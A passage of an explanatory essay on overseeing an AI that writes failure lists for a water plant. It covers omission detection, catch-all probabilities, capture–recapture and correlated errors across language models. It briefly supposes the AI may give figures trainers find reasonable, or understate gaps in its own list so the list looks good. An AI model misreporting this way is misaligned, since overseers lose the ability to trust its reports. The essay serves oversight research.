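*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the overseer's position. In its main review test, a model saw a definition and a list of words that were supposed to have that meaning, and had to say which words to remove and which to add. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family reviewed 240 lists of each kind.

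| Reviewer's size | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught | Unneeded words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model seems to be much better at finding omissions, until one looks at the last column. It proposed about five times as many unneeded words as the smaller models did, so some of its successes may just reflect a willingness to add. (The researchers took their answers from a dictionary database that lacks some genuine synonyms, so a few of the "unneeded" words were probably right.)

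An overseer would have the same trouble with an AI reviewer that proposed five extra causes for every fault tree, including complete ones. Engineers would have to investigate each proposal, and might stop reading them carefully before they reached a cause that was actually missing.

Chen and colleagues therefore corrected for false alarms when they tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI. They took the rate at which it caught a planted error and subtracted the rate at which it made the same kind of edit to a correct list. They also added an easier task with unambiguous answers. In this task, the model sees 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly satisfy the rule.

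| Task | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to a correct list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | Addition | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Words that fit a rule | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Words with a given meaning | Addition | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Words with a given meaning | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

On the rule task, the 9.2-point advantage for omissions is too small to distinguish from zero, while the 30.3-point advantage for additions is clearly positive. On the meaning task, GPT-5.1 was more likely to add something to a correct list than to recover a particular missing word.

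This correction may be too harsh. The model caught an omission only if it named the right missing word, but any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. A model guessing at random would rarely name the right word, so catching 56.9% of the omissions shows some skill even though the corrected figure is negative. That skill is hard to use because the reviewer's proposals look the same whether or not anything is missing.

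Reasoning helps with a related task, writing the lists. Chen and colleagues compared how well models did this with how well the same models judged single words. On the rule task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for writing and 0.93 for judging without step-by-step reasoning, and 0.98 for both with it. Reasoning raised the writing score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that can reason can go through the 15 words one at a time and apply the rule to each.

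Reasoning helped less consistently when there was no such rule. The models were given a description of what a program should do and had to write tests that would accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. With reasoning, Opus 4.8 improved from 0.65 to 0.86, while GPT-5.1 showed no improvement. A fault tree for a water plant is more like this second task, since nobody can give the AI a rule that picks out every cause of failure from a short list of candidates. The models were also writing their own lists, not reviewing someone else's, so these results don't show that a reasoning model would notice a missing branch.

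### An omission supplies no witness

The same pattern appears in poems, clinical notes and word lists because a reviewer can inspect an added item but has no entry to inspect when an item is missing. A witness is something an overseer can inspect that shows an error exists. If the AI's list contained a false cause, such as "leaves in the reservoir", the entry itself would be the witness. An engineer could ask whether leaves can let untreated water into the mains, and delete the entry if they can't.

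Chen and colleagues show that this difficulty would remain even if the reviewer never misjudged a cause. Suppose an engineer can name any cause and always learn correctly whether it belongs on the list. At one water plant, the AI's four branches are the only causes of failure, while a second plant has a fifth cause, the valve rhythm. Every question has the same answer at both plants unless the engineer names the rhythm. If there are more possible causes than the engineer has time to ask about, even a long series of reassuring answers cannot prove that the list is complete.

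The argument shows that a reviewer who finds no omissions has not established that the list is complete. Reviewers can still notice some omissions, and GPT-5.1 found more than half of them. The exception is a reviewer who has independent information about the size of the full list. Nobody has that information for a real plant, but an engineer who knew that the plant had five causes of failure would know that a list of four was incomplete, though not what to add.

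If each round of review removes false entries but adds no missing ones, the list becomes more accurate and looks better, but it is no more complete. Chen and colleagues report signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions and put its answer keys through an AI review. An automated grader attributed 316 errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. But the grader confirmed only a quarter of its own "fail" verdicts on questions of this type when it saw them again, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

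Asking the same model to try again didn't help much either. Chen and colleagues had each model write every list ten times, combined the results, and then had the model filter its own suggestions. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the correct entries, and the filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

### Reading the AI's list first

An engineer who reviews the AI's list has usually just read it, which may make the missing branch harder to think of. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI's analysis narrows the search of the people who check it, and gives four reasons. To show how they might combine, he assigns each one a number:

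- Engineers think in the AI's categories, which leaves 80% of the possible failures within reach.
- They spend most of their effort checking what the AI found, and keep 30% for looking elsewhere.
- They doubt their own findings when the AI did not list them, and retain only 70%.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule, which reduces the engineers' ability to 60% of normal.

Multiplied together, these leave about 10% of an engineer's normal ability to find failures that the AI missed. Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the failures and the AI 65%. The engineer who reads the AI's list first then finds only 0.10 × 0.85, or about 9%, of what the AI missed. Together they find

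0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.68

of the failures, which is 17 percentage points less than the engineer would have found alone.

All of these numbers are assumptions. Siddique says that nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering, and the 85% and 65% are also only illustrative. Some of the evidence he cites was measured in other fields. In an experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, for example, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was bad at. This suggests that AI help can make performance worse, but it doesn't show how much worse it would make a fault tree review.

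The 30% is probably too pessimistic. An engineer who spends 30% of the usual time searching should find more than 30% of the usual failures, because the easy ones tend to come first. Managers also decide whether to shorten the schedule, and a plant could choose not to. But the car experiments support at least the direction of the first assumption, since people who saw an incomplete tree gave too much weight to the branches they could see.

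Siddique compares this arrangement with two others. In one, the engineers and the AI write separate lists and then merge them. In the other, an engineer writes a list first and the AI looks for gaps in it. His headline figures are 68% for reading the AI's list first, 88% for separate lists and 90% for the engineer going first. However, the 68% assumes one engineer and the 88% assumes three. His formulas also allow a fairer comparison:

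| Arrangement | One engineer | Three engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers read the AI's list first | 68% | 73% |
| Separate lists, merged afterwards | 84% | 88% |

Separate lists still come out ahead by about 15 points. But the model has a problem, because the 84% is lower than the 85% that Siddique assumes for one engineer with no AI, and adding a second list to the engineer's cannot remove anything from it. This happens because the formula adds a penalty for blind spots that people and the AI share, without a check that the penalty is consistent with the engineer's assumed 85%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, as is the two-point difference between separate lists and the engineer going first.

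The case for having the engineers list failures first is fairly good even without the model. It takes some of the plant's engineering time, but it keeps the AI's categories from shaping the engineers' own ideas. The AI should also write its list before it sees theirs, since Siddique notes that an AI can become stuck in a human's way of dividing the problem.

Comparing the two lists afterwards also gives reviewers concrete evidence of some omissions, which they lack when they review the AI's list alone. If the engineers wrote "private well connected to the mains" and the AI did not, both sides can examine that cause, and the engineers need a reason to drop it other than its absence from the AI's list. The comparison cannot reveal a cause that both lists omit.

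### Omissions that nobody on the review can name

Every test described here used omissions that people could name. The car experimenters knew about ignition systems, and Fox and colleagues knew which fact they had removed from each note. A researcher has to know what was left out to score a reviewer's answer, and so does an overseer who plants omissions to test a reviewer.

The results apply quite directly to failures that people merely overlooked, such as the farmer's private well. They suggest that reading the AI's list and asking what is missing is a weak check, and that engineers should write their own list and go through the plant's drawings item by item.

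Human reviewers facing a concept gap probably won't do much better than reviewers did with omissions they could name. If mechanics underestimate the chance of an unlisted cause when the ignition system is left off the page, there is little reason to expect engineers to estimate it well when the missing cause is a valve rhythm they have never heard of. The remedies would also help much less. Engineers asked for more causes would list ones they can already think of, and a component-by-component check would find each valve in its proper place. An AI reviewer might do better if it had the missing concept, but it would still need a way to convey what it had found.

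A witness may not need to convey the whole concept. The models tested in AbsenceBench did much better when a marker showed where a line was missing, even though the marker didn't reveal the line's contents. An AI that knew about the valve rhythm but could not explain it might still be willing to add an entry such as "a cause I can't describe, most likely on these nights". The engineers could test the water on those nights, so the entry would be a witness even though nobody at the plant understood the cause.

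## What probability should "all other causes" carry?

An AI that suspects there is a cause it cannot describe can include that cause in the residual branch, "all other causes". The list then covers every case, but someone still has to estimate the residual branch's probability. Inspecting the pumps or valves won't provide that estimate. The four named branches add up to 0.0010 a year and the licence limit is 0.0020, so the plant complies only if the residual branch is below 0.0010.

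The probability of "all other causes" should not be zero. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, repeats Feduzi and Runde's example of someone who draws balls from an urn that she believes holds only red and black ones, and then draws a yellow one. The usual rule for revising probabilities multiplies the old probability by a measure of the new evidence, so yellow's probability would stay at zero even after she has drawn it, and she has to discard her calculation and start again.

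### Updating on the operating record

Kaplan and Garrick think analysts can assign the residual a number the same way as any other branch. They distinguish frequency from probability, which people often confuse. The frequency of a failure is how often it would happen if the plant ran for millions of years. Probability measures how confident an analyst is that the frequency has a particular value. An analyst who doesn't know the frequency of unlisted failures can spread probability over several possible values (the prior), then use Bayes' theorem to shift weight towards the values that make the evidence most likely. The evidence is that no unlisted failure has happened yet at this plant or at similar ones.

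Kaplan and Garrick give no worked figure for the residual, but one is easy to produce for the water plant. Suppose the yearly frequency *f* of unlisted failures is 0.0002, 0.002 or 0.02. The chance of *T* years without such a failure is (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so

new weight of *f* ∝ old weight of *f* × (1 − *f*)ᵀ

One analyst gives the three candidates equal weight. A more optimistic analyst gives them 90%, 9% and 1%. The table shows the average frequency for each analyst, which would go in the residual branch.

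| Prior | Before any evidence | After 10 quiet years at this plant | After 500 quiet years across 50 similar plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0074 | 0.0066 | 0.0007 |
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

Ten years of operation without a failure barely change either analyst's estimate. The estimates still differ by a factor of about 13, and the analysts disagree about whether the plant complies with its licence. After 500 plant-years without a failure, the estimates differ by a factor of less than three, and both analysts think the plant complies. Both are wrong if the missing cause has a frequency of 0.0020 per year, as in the running example. At that frequency, there is a 37% chance that fifty plants would all run for ten years without a failure.

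Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same total information must assign the same probabilities. This is plausible for a turbine fault, where knowledge of the design and experience at other plants inform the prior. It is much harder to say what information would settle the prior for causes nobody has thought of.

The record may also be a poor guide if people operate the other 49 plants, because their years without incident are little evidence about failures that an AI controller introduces. Derbyshire adds that decisions made in response to a risk analysis can create possibilities that did not exist at the time of the analysis. For instance, a manager reassured by the AI's list might stop the weekly hand sampling of the water, which would create a new way for the top event to happen.

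Kaplan and Garrick observe that the count of unlisted failures is always zero, because analysts would have listed any failure that had occurred. The count would therefore be zero even if three unforeseen failures had occurred during the 500 plant-years, provided the engineers had added each one to the list afterwards. A careless analyst would then arrive at the same 0.0007. The calculation works only if the engineers wrote the list before the record began and no failure has since forced them to extend it.

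### A hypothesis that predicts nothing in particular

Philosophers have a more basic objection. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. "Both pumps have failed" predicts that the chlorine level will drop while the flow stays normal, but "something not on the list has happened" makes no such prediction. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call this a catch-all hypothesis and argue that it has no content except the denial of the others, so it gives the evidence no definite probability. They also agree with the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should not get a numerical prior either.

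The water plant calculation avoids part of this objection because it uses only the number of failures and assumes that unlisted ones occur at a steady rate. Given a rate, we can calculate the chance of 500 quiet years. But an unlisted cause might need thirty years of corrosion before it does harm, in which case ten quiet years are no evidence against it. The calculation also can't use evidence beyond failure counts. If the chlorine meter gives an odd reading one night, nobody can work out how probable that reading is under "all other causes", or therefore how far the residual should rise.

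Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving this probability unspecified. In their example, a food inspector thinks that a restaurant's kitchen is either careful, so that each dish has a 1% chance of containing *Salmonella*, or careless, so that the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about 3 in 10,000 if it is careless. If she had considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the test, she would now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

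Then she thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her earlier near-certainty depended on the unstated assumption that one of her first two hypotheses was true.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism makes that condition explicit. In one version, the catch-all's prior and the probability it gives the evidence are both unspecified symbols. These cancel when the inspector compares two named hypotheses, so she can calculate how much more probable one is than the other, but not the probability of either. In the other version, she leaves the catch-all out and prefaces every probability with "if the truth is among the hypotheses I have named". Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend this second version for ordinary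 work and the first for when a new hypothesis turns up. The inspector then takes the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior retrospectively and keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses.

They accept that this yields only conditional beliefs. Those are enough for engineers investigating a failure to decide whether to check the pumps or the sensor first, but they don't help with the licence, which depends on the total. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the approach also loses a standard guarantee that a Bayesian's beliefs will eventually agree with the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee. People who invent a hypothesis after seeing the evidence can make it fit perfectly whether or not it is true, so they need some discipline in setting its prior.

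### Measuring surprise instead of probability

The economist G. L. S. Shackle also used a residual hypothesis to hold everything nobody had thought of, but he thought this did not solve the problem as long as people measured uncertainty by probability. Derbyshire, who wants risk analysts to adopt Shackle's ideas, describes the alternative Shackle proposed, called potential surprise. People rate how much each outcome would surprise them, given how they see the world now, on a scale from 0 for an outcome that seems perfectly possible to 10 for one that seems impossible.

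Potential surprise scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, as probabilities do. Suppose the engineers at the water plant divide all failures among their causes and give 17% to the residual. If they then discover a cause that should get 30%, the residual is too small to cover it, and they have to cut the shares of the pumps and valves even though nothing about those has changed. Derbyshire worries that a serious known danger could lose policymakers' attention this way. With potential surprise, the engineers give the new cause a score of, say, 2 and leave the other scores alone.

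This advantage is smaller for a fault tree than Derbyshire's argument suggests. The squeeze occurs when people divide a fixed 100%, but the branches of the water plant's tree have yearly probabilities, which need not add up to 100%. Adding a branch of 0.0020 raises the total and leaves the pumps' probability at 0.0004.

Potential surprise also provides no total, so the overseer has no figure to compare with a limit of 0.0020. Shackle's method of choosing between options doesn't need a total. For each option, people pick out the most striking good outcome and the most striking bad one, based on how large and how surprising each would be, and then compare these pairs. An overseer choosing between an AI controller and human operators would look at the worst result of each that would not be astonishing. That seems a reasonable way to think about irreversible harm, but a regulator can't use it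 to check whether a plant meets a numerical standard.

Shackle's question may be useful even to an overseer who sticks with probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues published a randomised trial of scenario planning in 2025. Participants asked for surprising values gave more extreme ones than participants asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values. Derbyshire notes that the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory.

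### One discovery, two revisions

Even if the overseer settles on a number, somebody may later find a new cause. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models how beliefs change when people learn of possibilities they had not been aware of. Under its rule, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. People in that model never expect to discover anything else, so *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome meaning "none of the above", to which people can assign a probability.

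We can infer this probability from an engineer's choices between bets. Suppose an engineer is equally happy with a bet that pays $100 if the next failure has a listed cause and a lottery ticket that has an 83% chance of paying $100. The engineer is in effect assigning a 17% probability to the next failure having an unlisted cause. An observer can settle the bet without knowing in advance what the unlisted cause might be.

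Suppose the residual at the water plant is 0.0002, which makes the total 0.0012. An engineer then discovers that a farmer's private well could contaminate the mains, with a yearly probability of 0.0001. The rule keeps the probabilities of the pumps, bypass valve, sensor and power cut in the ratio 4:3:2:1, but it doesn't determine the new residual, which Karni and Vierø allow to fall, rise or stay the same.

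The argument for lowering the probability of "all other causes" is that its 0.0002 was meant to cover causes like the well. The well now has its own line, at 0.0001, so 0.0001 is left for everything else and the total is still 0.0012.

The argument for raising the probability of "all other causes" is that if the AI and the engineers both missed something as ordinary as a well, they have probably missed other things too.

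A small calculation shows when each argument is right. Suppose the overseer began by giving 90% weight to the view that the AI's list is nearly complete, lacking only causes with a total probability of 0.0001, and 10% to the view that it is poor, lacking causes with a total probability of 0.0011. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0011 = 0.0002, the residual the overseer started with. Giving the well its own branch reduces the missing probability by 0.0001 on both views, leaving nothing missing on the first and 0.0010 on the second.

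| | Before the discovery | The discovery was equally likely on both views | The discovery was nine times as likely if the list was poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "the list is poor" | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Named branches | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Residual branch | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |

If the discovery was 2.25 times as likely with a poor list, the residual returns to 0.0002. So the overseer needs to know how the well was found. If the council was surveying every private well in the district and would have found this one however good the list was, lowering the residual is right. If an engineer thought of it within five minutes of seeing the list, the residual should probably go up.

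The kind of cause matters too. Karni and Vierø compare the exploration of the Earth, where each new region left fewer to find, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which raised questions nobody had known to ask. Finding the well is more like finding a new region, because a district has only so many wells. Learning about the dangerous valve rhythm would be more like discovering the structure of DNA, because the engineers would learn that the timing of harmless movements can cause a failure but would not know how many other dangerous rhythms there were.

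Keeping the old ratios is a sensible default, but it can be wrong. The engineers might learn that the valve rhythm had produced half of the events they had attributed to a faulty sensor. The sensor branch should then fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 while the pump branch stays the same. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original model so that a discovery can rule out some old possibilities. A discovery that introduces a new concept seems especially likely to change the old ratios, because the engineers had sorted past events without that concept.

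### How the grouping of causes changes the answer

When overseers ask experts for the probability of "all other causes", the answer depends on which causes the form lists separately. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each listed event, which is called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving each event the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know.

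*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgement as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief. Suppose an engineer at the water plant has knowledge that suggests unlisted causes account for 40% of failures. The engineer's answer gives 70% of the weight to that figure and 30% to an equal share for each line (both weights are invented).

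| Lines on the form | Equal share | Engineer's answer | Yearly residual, with named branches at 0.0010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A listed cause" and "all other causes" | 50% | 43% | 0.00075 |
| Four branches and "all other causes" | 20% | 34% | 0.00052 |
| The same, with pump failure split into twenty varieties | 4% | 29% | 0.00041 |

The engineer knows the same things in every row, yet the residual is nearly twice as large on the shortest form as on the longest. Whoever draws up the list, which at the water plant is the AI, can therefore shrink the residual by splitting the named branches, without writing anything false.

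The size of the effect probably varies. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported partition dependence but found that it varied more with context than expected. Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in people's lower and upper probabilities too.

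An overseer could also split "all other causes" into unlisted causes inside the plant, outside it and in the controller. This might counteract the tendency to give too little probability to a catch-all, which also appeared when researchers removed branches from the car tree. However, it gives unlisted causes three lines on the form, and so three equal shares of the probability. No grouping is neutral, so the safest course is to ask for estimates on several forms that group the causes differently and treat the spread of answers as part of the uncertainty.

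### Does the AI's own figure deserve more trust?

The AI could estimate the residual probability itself. It can read every incident report from every similar plant before it answers, which gives it an advantage over an engineer. It may also know about a cause it cannot express. An AI that tracks the valve rhythm could put 0.0020 in the residual branch, and that figure would reflect information that no person at the plant has.

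On the other hand, the AI may have learned to give whatever figure its trainers would find reasonable, and to write whatever list they would mark as complete. It is also estimating the gaps in its own list, and a low figure makes that list look good. The overseer should therefore give more weight to an AI figure that is much higher than the engineers' than to one that is much lower. A high figure is a reason to ask the AI what it has in mind and on which nights it expects trouble.

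The overseer can easily test whether the AI's residual is consistent. One test is to give the AI the three forms from the table above, each in a fresh session, and see whether the implied residual changes. Another is to repeat the car experiment on the AI by deleting the bypass valve, which carries 0.0003, and asking a fresh session for the residual, which should rise from 0.0002 to 0.0005. An AI that fails either test is no more reliable on this point than the people in the experiments. Passing both would show that the AI's estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

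Testing the accuracy of the AI's estimates for unlisted causes requires data on actual failures. If the AI gives unlisted causes a 17% share at many plants, about 34 of the next 200 failures there should have causes that were not on its lists. If 80 do, its estimates are much too low, and the overseer has some basis for scaling them up, as analysts do with multipliers from past programmes. Two hundred cases of untreated water in the mains would take far too long to collect, so the test would have to use minor faults such as pump stoppages. An AI could be well calibrated on those and still badly underestimate how likely a rare disaster is to have an unlisted cause.

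## What can rival enumerators reveal?

An enumerator is any person, team or AI system that produces a list of failures. The overseer of the water plant can ask a rival enumerator to write a second list without seeing the AI's list, so that the AI's categories don't influence it. If the second list includes even one failure that the AI left out, such as the private well, and an engineer confirms it, that proves the AI's list was incomplete.

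The overlap between the AI's list and a rival enumerator's list gives some evidence about how many failures both have missed, but a second list can't prove that the AI's list is complete. If the rival finds nothing new, either there is nothing to add or both enumerators have missed the same failures.

### Estimating what both lists missed

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch more. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch must have missed many. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) applies it to three lists to estimate how many people died in the Gaza conflict, including those on none of the lists.

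Suppose that A and B are AI systems, and each breaks the plant's branches down into specific failures. A lists 40, B lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists. Let n be the unknown total number of failures. A has found 40 of the n, so its chance of finding any given failure is about 40/n, and B's is about 35/n. If they search independently, the number that both find should be about

28 ≈ n × (40/n) × (35/n) = 40 × 35 / n

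which rearranges to

n ≈ 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

B found 28 of A's 40 failures, or 70%. If A's list is a fair sample of all the failures, B has found about 70% of them. B's list has 35 failures, so the total is about 50. Together, A and B have named 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different failures, so about 3 remain unnamed.

That figure is rough, with a standard error of about 2.3 by the usual approximation, so the number missing could easily be zero or seven. It is also an estimate of how many failures are missing, not of their total probability (the missing mass), which could be large even if only one failure is missing.

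The calculation makes four assumptions, which Dulce Rubio and colleagues state for populations in general. At the water plant they would be:

- The set of failures stays the same while A and B write their lists.
- Each enumerator finds every failure equally easily, and no failure is impossible to find.
- A is no more likely to find a failure that B finds than one that B misses.
- Whoever compares the lists matches the entries without mistakes.

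More lists allow the overseer to relax some of these assumptions, but never all of them. With three lists, there are eight possible patterns of which lists include a failure. The overseer can count the failures in seven of them, but has to estimate how many are in the eighth, where no list includes the failure. The standard model has eight unknown quantities and only seven counts to fit, so analysts have to fix one quantity by assumption. They usually assume no effect involving all three lists beyond the effects between pairs. The overseer cannot test this assumption with those seven counts.

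### The record in software inspection

After several inspectors have read the same document for defects, a software manager also has to decide whether another round is worthwhile. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) describes how capture–recapture helps. If most of the known defects were each found by only one inspector, many others probably remain, and if several inspectors found the same ones, few probably do. The paper reports that this method was more accurate than fitting a curve to the number of defects found. Its main problem was that it needed at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates, and an overseer with one AI and one rival has only two.

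A larger test comes from crowdtesting, where many online workers report bugs in an app. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) applied capture–recapture to 218 testing tasks with 46,434 reports, treating each batch of reports as a separate list. In the second half of testing, the median error in the predicted number of bugs was below 3%.

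The paper tests several versions of the method, including some that allow for bugs that are harder to find than others. Allowing for these bugs can change the estimate a lot. In the paper's worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch. The formula estimates 24 bugs in total, but would give about 18 without its correction for hard-to-find bugs.

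The low error is encouraging, but nobody knows how many bugs an app really has. In a pilot study of the same tasks, Wang and colleagues used the number of bugs that the workers eventually reported as the total. If the 3% error was also measured against that number, it shows that the method can predict how many bugs more workers of the same kind would find, but it shows nothing about bugs that all of them missed.

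### Three ways to get the wrong answer

The table shows what happens to the estimate for A and B when an assumption fails.

| Situation | Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 28 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| The plant has 20 further failures that neither A nor B can find | 28 | 50 | 3 | 23 |
| The plant has 70 failures, and A and B tend to find the same ones | 28 | 50 | 3 | 23 |
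| The engineers recognise only 20 of the 28 shared entries | 20 | 70 | 15 | 3 |
| The engineers wrongly match four more pairs of entries | 32 | 44 | 1 | 3 |

The first three rows look identical to the overseer. The 20 further failures in the second row don't affect either list or the overlap, so the estimate would be the same if there were 20,000 of them. A failure that depends on a concept neither system has would belong in the second row.

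In the third row, either system could in principle find any of the failures, but both tend to miss the same ones. Independent enumerators with lists of 40 and 35 would share about 20 of the 70 failures (40 × 35 / 70). A and B share 28 because they learned from similar material, and this larger overlap makes their lists look more complete than they are.

Concept gaps make the last assumption, correct matching, hard to meet. Suppose A lists "dosing interval exceeded" and B describes the same failure as a pattern in the flow readings. The engineers may count these as two failures, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. If instead A lists "valve fault" and B describes the dangerous valve rhythm, an engineer who has never heard of the rhythm will probably treat the two entries as one failure. This lowers the estimate and discards the only evidence that A's list lacks the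 rhythm.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

How much the overlap misleads depends on how often enumerators miss the same things. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification and the versions vote on each output. Voting works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program, without communicating, to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

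*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using three programming languages and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

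Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs would outvote it.

Studies of language models' answers to test questions also find shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they had different developers and architectures.

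Wrong answers can coincide more often than random choice would predict simply because some of them seem right to almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline, which accounts for how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. But an error that every enumerator makes is still a blind spot for the overseer, whatever its cause.

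Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend across 130 models. They built on a measure that corrects for accuracy:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and found that more capable models were more similar to each other.

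Forecasting is a little closer to the overseer's problem because the answer doesn't exist yet. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

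Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which probably accounts for part of the 0.77. Two forecasters who give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has a blind spot.

### Results on newer models

The models in the last three studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. They compared these with Gemini models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. By their measure, m judges with a mean error correlation of ρ are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges.

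| Judges | Number | Mean accuracy | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

(By the same formula, Spiro's three forecasters are worth about 1.2, slightly fewer than the 1.3 he reports.)

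GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Getting the rival list from another company's model therefore may not add much independence.

The errors of a frontier model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Pairing a strong enumerator with a weaker, quite different one is useful only if the weaker one finds failures that the stronger one misses. The low correlation doesn't show that it can, because a judge that guessed at random would also make errors unrelated to anyone else's.

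Asking the same model again is no substitute for asking a rival. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so combining them would cancel some of the noise but not the error in that average. The average errors of different models were also correlated, at about 0.64 to 0.67 by the more robust measures.

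None of these studies asked models to list failures. The test in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is somewhat closer, because models answered 100 open-ended prompts and software scored how similar their answers were. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), argues that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed the original paper's similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so there may be some real convergence too. An overseer who used such software to match entries would overestimate the overlap, because the software would score many different failures of one water plant as similar.

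### Pairs can look fine while the whole group fails

Merging lists is less demanding than voting, because a failure gets onto the merged list if any one enumerator finds it. The overseer therefore needs to know how often all the enumerators miss the same failure. Correlations between pairs of enumerators do not determine this, as an invented example shows. Three enumerators, A, B and C, each miss two of four failures.

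| Failure | Case 1: missed by | Case 2: missed by |
|---|---|---|
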